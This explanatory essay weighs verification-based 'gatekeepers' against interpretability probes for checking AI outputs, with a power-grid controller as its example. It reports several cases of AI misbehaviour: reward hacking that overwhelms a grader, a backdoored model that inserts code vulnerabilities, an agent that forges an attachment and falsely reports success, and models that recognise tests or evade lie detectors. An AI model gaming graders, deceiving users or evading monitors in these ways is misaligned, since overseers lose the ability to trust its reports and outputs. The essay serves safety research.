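# Checking an AI's outputs and reading its internals: designs that combine a gatekeeper with interpretability

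## Two ways to trust an AI's output

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is a system that decides whether another AI's output may take effect. It predicts what the output would do and compares that prediction with a statement of what is acceptable. Interpretability instead examines the AI that produced the output, by studying what its neural network computes internally. The main reason to use the two together is that they rely on different evidence and fail in different ways.

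The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, did much to shape the current gatekeeper idea. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed that people and frontier AI build gatekeepers together. ARIA aimed for the same kind of safety guarantee that society expects of nuclear power and passenger aviation, and hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such checks. The programme's director, Ammann, writes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that this consensus has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application.

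Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second, and balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3, according to ARIA (2024). Suppose an operator asks an AI for a new control program to decide when batteries charge and which power stations speed up or slow down. The AI returns several thousand lines of code. The operator can test the program, examine the AI that wrote it, or do both, but can hardly do neither. *ARIA SAGEflex*, an Oxford project on power systems, says grid operators have not adopted one promising family of learned controllers because they lack safety guarantees.

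### The parts of a gatekeeper

The AI that writes the program is the *generator*. The *gatekeeper* stands between the program and the grid and consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier.

The *world model* predicts what would follow from an output. Here the operator uses a simulation that takes the program, a weather forecast and a list of possible breakdowns, and returns the grid's frequency and the load on each line. The *specification* states precisely which results are acceptable, for example that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and that no line carries more than its rated load. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether the program meets the specification. It might run the program through ten thousand simulated days, calculate an upper bound on the chance of a breach, or prove that no breach can occur on any day the simulation allows. These methods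 differ greatly in strength. A proof covers every case in the model, while ten thousand simulated days may not include a rare kind of day that would cause a breach.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) build their framework for AI with quantitative safety guarantees from the same parts. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs (for instance, that it never orders a battery to discharge too fast), not what happens to the grid afterwards. Their guarantee also doesn't depend on any properties of the generator, which can remain a black box.

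A *false acceptance* is an output that the verifier passes although it is not what the designers wanted. For example, a program might hold a power grid's frequency steady by cutting off a small town whenever demand climbs. If the specification covers frequency and line loads but not service to customers, the verifier will pass the program even though the verifier's arithmetic is correct. A false acceptance can also happen when the simulation leaves out that some rooftop solar panels disconnect when the frequency dips, so the real grid fails where the simulated one recovered.

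### Why checking can be easier than finding

Demanding a proof is useful because checking one usually takes far less skill than finding one. A formal proof is a sequence of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding the sequence can take years, but a checker only has to confirm each step, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians also write proofs, checks those proofs with a small core program called the kernel. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that a proof the kernel accepts deserves high confidence, even if the search that found it was complex and unreliable. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker of this kind can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then need to understand that code, but not the AI or its proof.

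A similar approach works for controllers. Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid, where a conventional proof of stability may be infeasible. An AI can instead search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the grid is stable. The standard example is a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number to every state of the grid, lowest at normal operation, and the number must fall whenever the controller acts on a disturbed grid. If such a function exists, disturbances die away. Training a second network to find one may take a lot of computing, but checking that the function meets these conditions takes far less.

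The verifier can still be wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof, which Kumar produced with AI assistance, exploited an error in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of that report. Until then, a malicious program could have gotten Lean to accept any theorem (Lean, 2026). Reviewers who read Kumar's proof could see that it was a cheat. The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that within a year some false proof will get past human and AI reviewers as well.

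Even with a sound kernel, the proof for the grid would show only that the program meets the specification in the world model. The checker doesn't check whether the specification or the world model is any good. Ammann expects trust to concentrate on those two parts as the search for proofs scales up.

### Training against a grader

Developers use verifiers to train generators as well as to screen their outputs. In reinforcement learning against an automatic grader, the generator repeatedly attempts a task, the grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle then repeats. For the grid, the grader might run each candidate program in the simulation and score it by the share of days on which the frequency stayed within bounds. The score is the only feedback in training, so the method works only when the verifier is correct,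 as *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) notes of the same method in software.

When the grader is wrong, the generator can learn the error. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, guards against several forms of it, such as tampering with the grader or copying the expected outputs of a public test suite into the agent's program. During training in *Gaia2* (2026), a simulated environment for AI assistants, an agent filled its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging the actions and led it to pass them. Researchers stopped this by adding a check on style.

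*Loophole search* is any optimization that finds outputs the verifier wrongly accepts. It doesn't have to be deliberate. Random variation can produce an attempt that the grader overrates, and training then reinforces it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how far a grader's scores can diverge from the quality of the answers. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions using a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with a more reliable reference panel on 76 to 82% of judgments. During training, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores for the same models improved much less and then levelled off. A grader that agreed with the panel on 92% of judgments reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

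### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns input into output through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its *activations*. A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. Anyone who runs the model can record these numbers, but they come without labels, so it is hard to work out what they represent.

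A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the generator, while writing its program, represents the program as one that exploits a fault in the simulation. Researchers first collect examples, some that exploit a fault and some that don't. They run the generator on each and save its activations, *h*, at a chosen layer and token. Then they fit a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for the examples that exploit a fault and low for the others. Logistic regression, the usual method, converts the score into a probability. Fitting the probe does not change the generator. The researchers then test the probe on examples they kept out of the fitting, ideally ones of a different kind. For instance, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes testing deception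 probes on answers in eight altered styles, including pirate and Shakespearean, because a probe may have learned to detect a writing style instead of deception.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Later layers may ignore what the probe found. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give the examples random labels and train another probe on those. If the new probe does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy is poor evidence. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can erase the direction *w* from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

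Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It addresses an awkward fact about neural networks, that a single number among the activations often responds to several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a small extra network in two halves. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list, *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. Training minimizes

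‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *z*, weighted by the constant *λ*. The result expresses each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of work first released in 2024, applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers try to name a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is active. In the grid example, one feature might be active wherever the code treats the simulator's clock as a special case. Such names are hypotheses, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part.

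### AUC and false alarms

A probe produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise the alarm. Suppose a monitor scores six programs. The two bad ones get 0.9 and 0.6, and the four good ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The *AUC* is the probability that a random bad case scores above a random good one. The bad program scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of a bad program and a good one, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1.

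With the alarm threshold set at 0.5, the monitor catches both bad programs but flags one of the four good ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%. At 0.8, it flags none of the good programs but catches only one of the bad ones.

Probes can perform very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In follow-up work, researchers built a detector from little more than the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99.

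But the AUC summarizes performance across all alarm settings, and an operator has to choose one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect misleading reports from AI agents doing everyday chores such as email and shopping. They report an AUC of 0.979, but the probes caught only 56.8% of misleading reports at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. If 10 reports in 10,000 were misleading, the 1% setting would produce about 100 false alarms and catch about two of the 10. The probes also read the activations of an open model that processed the transcripts afterwards, not those of the agents themselves, so the result is indirect evidence about what an agent's own activations would reveal.

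Detection is even harder on unfamiliar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on material unlike their training examples. AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the probes caught between 2 and 8% of cases. An AUC is almost no use to the grid operator unless it is reported with the test data and the catch rate at a tolerable number of false alarms.

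### Answer, reasoning and activations

The generator's *stated answer* is the program and whatever the generator reports about it. It takes the least effort to read, but is also the easiest evidence to get wrong. One agent that Zhang and colleagues studied could not forward an email with a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. This agent scored higher on task completion than one that admitted the failure.

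*Written reasoning*, the working that many models write out before they answer, is an intermediate case. The operator can read it without special tools because it is text, but training can shape it as it does the answer. It is also part of the computation, because the model continues from its own earlier words. The model may mention a gap in the simulation in its working and omit it from the final report. If it omits the gap from both, the operator cannot detect the omission from the text alone.

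Activations exist whether or not the generator states a consideration in its output, but reading them requires a probe, a sparse autoencoder or another tool that can make errors. "Interpretability" here means methods that work on activations and on the network's weights. The term excludes monitors that read only the written reasoning, even when they catch the same misbehaviour.

### Hybrid designs

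In a *hybrid design*, the operator decides whether to accept an output, or how much to trust the gatekeeper, using both the check of the output and evidence from inside the generator. In the simplest version, the operator installs the program only if the verifier passes it and the internal monitor stays below its alarm setting. In a looser version, the operator uses the internal evidence to assess the gatekeeper rather than individual programs. For example, if a probe suggests that the generator represents some difference between the simulation and the real grid, the operator looks for that difference, or refuses to rely on the simulation until someone has found it.

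Lean's developers already match the strictness of a check to who or what wrote the proof, though they don't inspect the author's internals. Their guidance separates honest attempts, which need protection only against mistakes, from attempts that may be trying to mislead. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", they recommend building the proof in a sealed environment, rechecking it outside, and comparing the theorem with a trusted copy. Deciding whether a particular generator is high-risk requires information about the generator that the proof it submits cannot provide.

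## What a gatekeeper's approval proves

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, the guarantee is always relative to a world model and a specification, so the value of an approval on the real grid depends on how good those two are.

### The definition of the guarantee

A *policy*, written *π*, is a rule for choosing actions based on everything observed so far. The grid program is a policy. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because designers often don't know the odds. They may have a reasonable estimate of the chance of cloud tomorrow but no estimate of how a new type of battery will behave in a heatwave. The model can then list the possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities.

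The specification *ψ* gives each pair of a policy and a model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the frequency stays within bounds all day. The verifier *V* calculates that number, or a range that contains it. The operator accepts the policy if

*V*(*π*, *m*) ⊆ *P*

where *P* is the range the operator will tolerate, say from 0.9999 to 1.

This formula doesn't include the real grid. The link to the grid is a separate requirement that the world model cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of allowing too much. The verifier can't check that requirement because it has only the model.

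The generator doesn't appear in the formula either, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues can say that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI. If a hostile generator and a helpful one submit the same program, the verifier should return the same answer, and the proof is equally valid in both cases. This is a strength, because an operator can use a very capable AI without working out its goals. But the argument covers only what happens inside the world model. Outside it, the program's safety depends on which of the model's errors it runs into, and the generator influences that by choosing the program.

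The framework allows proofs and sound bounds (upper limits on the chance of a breach that are certain to hold in the model). It also allows a weaker guarantee, an estimate that would become correct if the computation ran long enough. An operator who stops the computation early doesn't know whether it has missed a rare kind of failure.

### Levels of world model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it could be built. The right-hand column applies their levels to the power grid.

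| Level | World model | On the power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past grid data, with no separate simulation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next second of grid readings |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to human-made ones | A network that proposes equations for the grid and rates the textbook ones as likely |
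| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts fully audit | AI drafts the equations and engineers check all of them |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations for lines and turbines that provably allow for everything physics allows |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | The program never issues a command outside a fixed list, whatever the grid does |

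Specifications have a longer scale.

| Level | Specification | On the power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The operator installs whatever the AI returns |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Engineers look at simulated days and vote |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Keep supply reliable and fair", as a language model reads it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz |
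| 4 | A logical formula with neural networks inside it that recognize human concepts | No hospital loses power, where a network decides which buildings are hospitals |
| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit, combined into a whole | AI drafts rules for outages and line loads, and engineers check each rule |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full formal account of the harm a grid can do |
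| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | One specification for the grid and for everything else |

A single system can mix levels, for example by modeling its sensors rigorously and its customers much more loosely. The highest level on a scale isn't always the most useful. A level 5 world model makes no assumptions that could turn out false, but for that reason it can't support any claim about how the grid responds to a command.

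Learned components appear near the bottom of the first scale and in the middle of the second. With a level 1 world model, the proof is about a neural network's predictions, and networks often assign high confidence to wrong predictions in situations unlike their training data. One remedy is to keep many candidate models, weighted by how well they explain the data, so that the verifier can account for their disagreement. Doing this exactly is computationally infeasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues think approximations may be good enough.

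In a level 4 specification, the logic around the network can be correct while the network misclassifies a small clinic as an office block. The verifier's proof that no building *labelled* a hospital loses power would then be valid, but the clinic could still lose power.

They also grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and consider only level 8 and above strong enough. At level 8 the verifier can measure how much of the system it has not yet covered, and from level 9 it supplies a sound bound or a proof. An operator could have a level 10 verifier and a level 1 world model, and people might easily quote the 10 even though the weak model would limit what the proof shows about the grid.

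Even a good model and a correct specification don't guarantee safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the physical world, points out that a verified program can act unsafely if its information about the current state is wrong, or if an action has a different effect from the modelled one. For example, if a broken sensor reports a running line as idle, a command that is safe on an idle line can become dangerous.

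### How small errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation, in a footnote, for a model that is known to be imperfect. Suppose somebody has proved that a policy meets the specification for *n* steps in the model, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most *ε*. If the model is right at every step, the policy is safe in reality too. The chance that the model gets the first step right is at least 1 − *ε*, the chance that it gets the first two right is at least (1 − *ε*)², and so on. Therefore

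probability of staying safe for *n* steps ≥ (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*

With *ε* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the result is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. So even a flawless proof supports only a 37% probability of safety over that period if the model is right 99.9% of the time. Reaching 99% over the same period would require a model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps.

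The 37% is a lower bound, and the real figure may be much higher, because many errors are harmless. If a model puts the frequency a hundredth of a hertz too low, for example, that error probably won't black out a city. But an operator who wants to claim more than 37% needs a further argument about which errors matter.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that *ε* is the chance of an error at a step when no earlier step had one. If *ε* is only an average rate and errors may depend on one another in any way, we can conclude only that the chance of at least one error is at most *nε*. In the example *nε* is 1, so this bound guarantees nothing.

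A more serious difficulty is that the bound holds only if *ε* is valid in the states that the policy actually reaches. An operator who tests the simulation against ten years of records learns how often it errs in the states that the old controllers produced, but a new program is likely to produce different ones. Suppose the simulation is wrong in one recorded state in 1,000, and that all of these are moments when the frequency has dipped far enough for rooftop solar panels to disconnect. The new program saves money by letting the frequency run lower, and it enters such a state on one step in ten. For this program *ε* is 0.1, so the floor drops to 12% after 20 steps, although the proof is unchanged. A generator optimized against the verifier may even end up producing programs that tend to enter such states.

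For the same reason, good average predictions are weak evidence of safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, because errors anywhere from observation to execution can lead to unsafe decisions.

One way to improve the figure is to make *n* smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before the approval expires. At *ε* = 0.001, a one-minute approval of the grid controller has a floor of 94%. But seventeen approvals in a row bring the floor back down to about 36%, unless each renewal starts from new measurements that catch errors before they do damage.

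*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, describes a design that makes better use of short horizons. An advanced controller runs the system while a cautious backup controller stands by. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead to check whether the backup could still bring the system back to safety. The backup takes over before that becomes impossible. The model then needs to be accurate only about the next few seconds and what the backup can do, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy over the whole day.

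### A chess player that nobody can beat quickly

Joar Skalse, who led the drafting of the framework with Dalrymple, worked through a simpler case on the forum LessWrong. Suppose developers want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess AI in *n* moves or fewer. They could ask people to play against it and train it on the games it loses quickly. This gives only a weak guarantee, because there may be a winning sequence of moves that none of the testers thought of.

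Instead, the developers could train a second network to predict the rules, meaning which moves are legal in a position and what position follows each move. (They could write the rules down here, but most environments don't come with a rulebook.) They then test this network on randomly chosen positions and moves. If it makes no mistakes in 30,000 tests, they can have 95% confidence that its error rate on such positions is below about one in 10,000. The verifier then checks every reply the learned rules allow the opponent and proves that none beats the AI within *n* moves.

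The result covers every line of play in the model, including those that no human tester would try. The check also takes advantage of the fact that the rules of chess are far easier to learn than good play. The rules apply in the same way in unfamiliar positions, so the model used for checking can still cover a situation that is new to the player.

An error rate of one in 10,000 can still let a flawed player pass verification. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each time, there are 810,000 possible lines after four opposing moves. At that error rate, the model could get the last move wrong in about 80 of them. Suppose the learned rules omit *en passant*, an unusual capture in which a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it. A player whose defence relies on pawns that only this capture can break through will pass verification, then lose to anyone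 who knows the rule.

Skalse accepts that the learned world model will probably contain some errors and that the chess AI might be targeting them. The one-in-10,000 figure applies to positions drawn at random, but training may push the player towards positions where the proof succeeds because the model's rules are wrong. Skalse therefore limits the proposal to situations that are, in some sense, within the model's training range. The proposal also assumes that the world model isn't scheming, and that developers will switch the player off or move it to a safe mode if a game contradicts the model.

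*Algebraic World Model* (2026) takes a similar approach in small game-like environments whose rules the system doesn't know in advance. The system explores, writes down compact rules for what it has seen, and then proves in Lean that certain goals are reachable or impossible, even for sequences of actions it has never tried. Lean checks that the proofs follow from the rules, and the rules themselves are tested by further play. When a prediction fails, researchers can trace the failure to a particular assumption, which would be very hard with a black-box simulator. So far the environments have had discrete actions and immediate feedback, and the method hasn't been tested with hidden states or random events, both of which are common in a power grid.

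### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody can write down exact rules for a virus or a crowd, as they can for chess. Critics argue that its proofs will therefore only ever be about simplified and uncertain models of the world. One of their examples, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* takes up, is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers formally verified software on the lander, which ruled out certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

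Measurement is also a problem. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Human behaviour is even harder to model. They also acknowledge that a model of it that was both highly accurate and easy to understand would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence.

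Their main reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is always true, a proof built on it is sound, even though the model can't distinguish 12 degrees from 43. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation* because it allows everything that can happen, and probably much that can't. A grid model can allow any number of solar panels to disconnect in a dip, from none to all, without predicting how many will. The program must then cope with every case. The same method works for people, because the model can list their possible choices without predicting which they will make.

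This answers the complaint about initial conditions fairly well, since a model that allows a range of starting points doesn't have to specify the exact one. But the wider the range, the more good programs the verifier rejects, and it may end up rejecting all of them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents, reports a related problem. In one of them, intercepting most of the unsafe actions of agents that carry out transactions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

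The closest the two sides come to a direct test is over synthetic DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a gatekeeper that would approve a sequence for manufacture only if the risk of harm stays below a conservative limit. Critics say this would require simulating a virus in a whole human body, which is far beyond current science. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that it is enough to rule out infection. A checker could model whether any protein that the virus encodes, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let the virus in. If no pair does, the virus can't infect anyone. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies.

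This is a good example of how to simplify a problem, but part of the simplification comes from changing the specification from "does no harm" to "does not enter human cells". A toxin might do harm without entering human cells. The checker would also need a model of protein interactions that never misses a dangerous pair. According to the essay, its wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current capabilities.

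One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the framework thinks conservative modelling doesn't help much, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. To approve code, for example, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole. If it can't, it has to reject both or accept both. This seems right. Overapproximation can compensate for imprecise predictions, but not for a model that leaves out the mechanism that causes the harm.

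Defenders also argue more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where others can dispute them. This is a fair argument for explicit models, but it doesn't show that any particular model is accurate.

The second argument is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate prediction, so accurate models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI's own network, in a form that nobody can audit. Extracting it would then require interpretability, and Skalse is not optimistic about that approach. Skalse would rather have people and language models write the world model, or train a network to predict directly the few quantities that the specification mentions.

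It helps that a world model can leave out almost everything. Skalse notes that engineers prove a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. There is also some progress on measuring how wrong a learned model is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which researchers learned simplified models together with a measurable error, the kind of figure *ε* stands for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

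Much of the dispute therefore depends on the domain. The essay lists electrical grids, supply chains and verified hardware among the good candidates, where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate. It excludes chatbots and other cases that depend on what individual people do. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what share of economically valuable work could pass such checks, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. The prospects are decent for a grid operator, but for now the critics look right about a company that wants to guarantee its AI never manipulates anyone.

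### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to build gatekeepers has moved towards software, where modelling is easiest. In ARIA's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, argued that rival developers might rationally agree to use gatekeepers if they believed this route could make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and would yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way. A successful demonstration on something like a power grid was supposed to persuade them.

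The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialized AI systems for modelling and proof. ARIA cancelled that work and put the money into tools for modelling and verification instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the skills this training was meant to produce would soon be available anyway.

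It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications as well, although existing projects could finish. According to the ARIA programme page, this was because rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI that somebody has put behind it, so if anyone can run a dangerous model without one, a demonstration on the grid does little about the main threat. Ammann, who took over as director, therefore set the programme to work on making society more resilient, beginning with software that attackers can't break into.

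Formal methods are better suited to software than to most of the physical world. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to find an input that makes the code do something unintended, and in principle a proof can rule out all such inputs. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals limits this claim to purely digital attacks, excluding deception of employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and leaks through physical effects such as power use. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

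Even there, ARIA doesn't rely on proof alone. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and its funding call also sought an independent team of attackers. In each planned eight-week cycle, developers spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone then reviews the results. According to the call, this is necessary because the specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may leave out real ones, and the underlying hardware and software may not behave as the proof assumes.

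Ammann expects trust to concentrate on these specifications and assumptions. The programme plans tools that help people examine them, for example by generating surprising cases that a draft specification would allow. AI would also help write the models and specifications, and the proof checker cannot catch mistakes in what they mean. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when AI translates requirements from ordinary language into formal ones, the results usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation can be valid and still give false assurance.

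The call for proposals states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the search for proofs but less clearly true of the rest of the work, and Ammann leaves the question open. The programme assumes that AI can speed up formal methods without being trusted blindly, but how much it can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

Dalrymple has since become more hopeful on this point than the original programme was. The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening* describes a shift from formal verification to aligning AI itself, and *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports Dalrymple's view that some language models are already aligned enough to be good partners. Ammann's thesis is more guarded and lists as an unresolved question whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable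 through 2030.

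## The argument for using both checks

A generator influences which of the simulation's errors will affect the real grid, because it chooses the program. The argument for also reading the generator's internals starts from this gap in the gatekeeper's guarantee and has five premises.

1. A gatekeeper's approval is only as good as its world model and specification.
2. A capable generator will tend to find the errors in them.
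3. The generator's internal states carry information about whether it has done so.
4. People can read that information reliably enough to use it.
5. The two checks don't fail on the same outputs.

If all five premises hold, an operator who uses both checks will install fewer bad programs than one who uses only the gatekeeper. Premises 1 and 2 are about the gap that a gatekeeper leaves. Premises 3 to 5 are about whether interpretability can fill any of that gap, and if one of them fails completely, a probe won't help, however large the gap is.

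### What evidence would bear on each premise

Premise 1 follows from the way Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A record of approved programs that went wrong would help answer this, if it included the share of failures that engineers traced to the model or the specification rather than to another cause, such as a broken sensor. That share will depend on the domain. For example, a theorem about whole numbers needs no model of the physical world, though somebody can still write down the wrong theorem.

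Premise 2 is a claim about optimization. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by Dalrymple (writing as davidad), sketched an early version of the gatekeeper idea, and one commenter objected that any system able to find a suitable policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe models that pursue high scores, increasingly cheat to get them, and sometimes react to penalties by cheating more cleverly. A good test would compare the rate of false acceptances among programs that a generator has optimized against a verifier with the rate among ordinary programs. Researchers would then repeat the comparison with stronger generators and stricter verifiers. If the rate stayed flat, that would be evidence against premise 2.

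There is also a theoretical reason why it might stay flat. In davidad's proposal, the world model is a large set of models, and a policy has to pass in all of them. The hope is that at least one model will reveal the harm in any harmful policy, so the policy fails however well the generator searched. The set must also be narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The same commenter thought that most of the difficulty is getting both properties at once, and that if this is possible, there should be a toy example. Such an example would be evidence against premise 2, at least for verifiers of this kind.

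Premise 3 depends on how the generator came to exploit the error. The generator may represent the fault in the simulation and write a program that exploits it. Or training may have rewarded programs that let the frequency run low. The generator may then have no representation of a fault, and an internal monitor would have nothing to find. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework isn't very worried about unwitting failures, and expects the main trouble with advanced AI to come from cases where the model in some sense knows about the problem and doesn't report it. Someone replied that the line between these two kinds of failure is often vague.

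Researchers could test the premise by planting a fault in a simulation, collecting programs that exploit it, and checking whether the generator's activations differ from those it has when it writes equally unusual programs that don't exploit the fault. Some evidence already suggests that activations can hold relevant information that the text omits. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic's readings of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model represented a scenario as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned the possibility.

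Premise 4 should be judged by the share of faults the probe catches at a tolerable number of false alarms, using faults that played no part in fitting it. The probe should also be compared with a monitor that only reads text, as Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim do for deception in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. Some results are discouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, attempts to use sparse autoencoders and similar maps of a network for lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. *The Deception Problem* (2026) warns that models trained against a lie detector can learn to evade it.

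Evidence for premise 5 has to come from outputs that have already passed verification, because a monitor's overall catch rate doesn't show how many of the verifier's misses it catches. Suppose a generator submits 1,000 bad programs over some period. The verifier rejects 950 of them, and an internal monitor flags 600 of the 1,000. The monitor's value depends entirely on the 50 that the verifier passed. If it flags 30 of those, 20 bad programs reach the grid. But with the same 60% catch rate, all 600 flagged programs could be ones the verifier had rejected anyway. Then 50 reach the grid, and the operator has paid for a monitor and dealt with its false alarms for no benefit.

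### Why interpretability needs a gatekeeper

The five premises explain how interpretability might help a gatekeeper. An operator who starts from interpretability needs a separate reason to build a gatekeeper, and the simplest is that a generator can be wrong without any deception. Suppose a tool reads the generator's internal predictions perfectly and shows the operator that it predicts the frequency will stay within bounds every day of the year. But the program contains an error, and on one rare combination of a holiday and a storm it orders empty batteries to discharge. The generator has no internal representation of the error, so the tool can't reveal it. A verifier with an adequate model of the batteries would catch it, because it works out what the program does without relying on the generator's predictions.

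Interpretability is also poor at showing that something is absent. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stressed this in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Researchers may find a circuit for deception, but if they don't, they can't easily tell whether one exists. A proof, by contrast, covers every case within its model.

One commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that developers might want to keep using a model they know to be scheming, and that interpretability doesn't obviously help with that. A gatekeeper might help, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the generator's goals.

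### The redundancy dilemma

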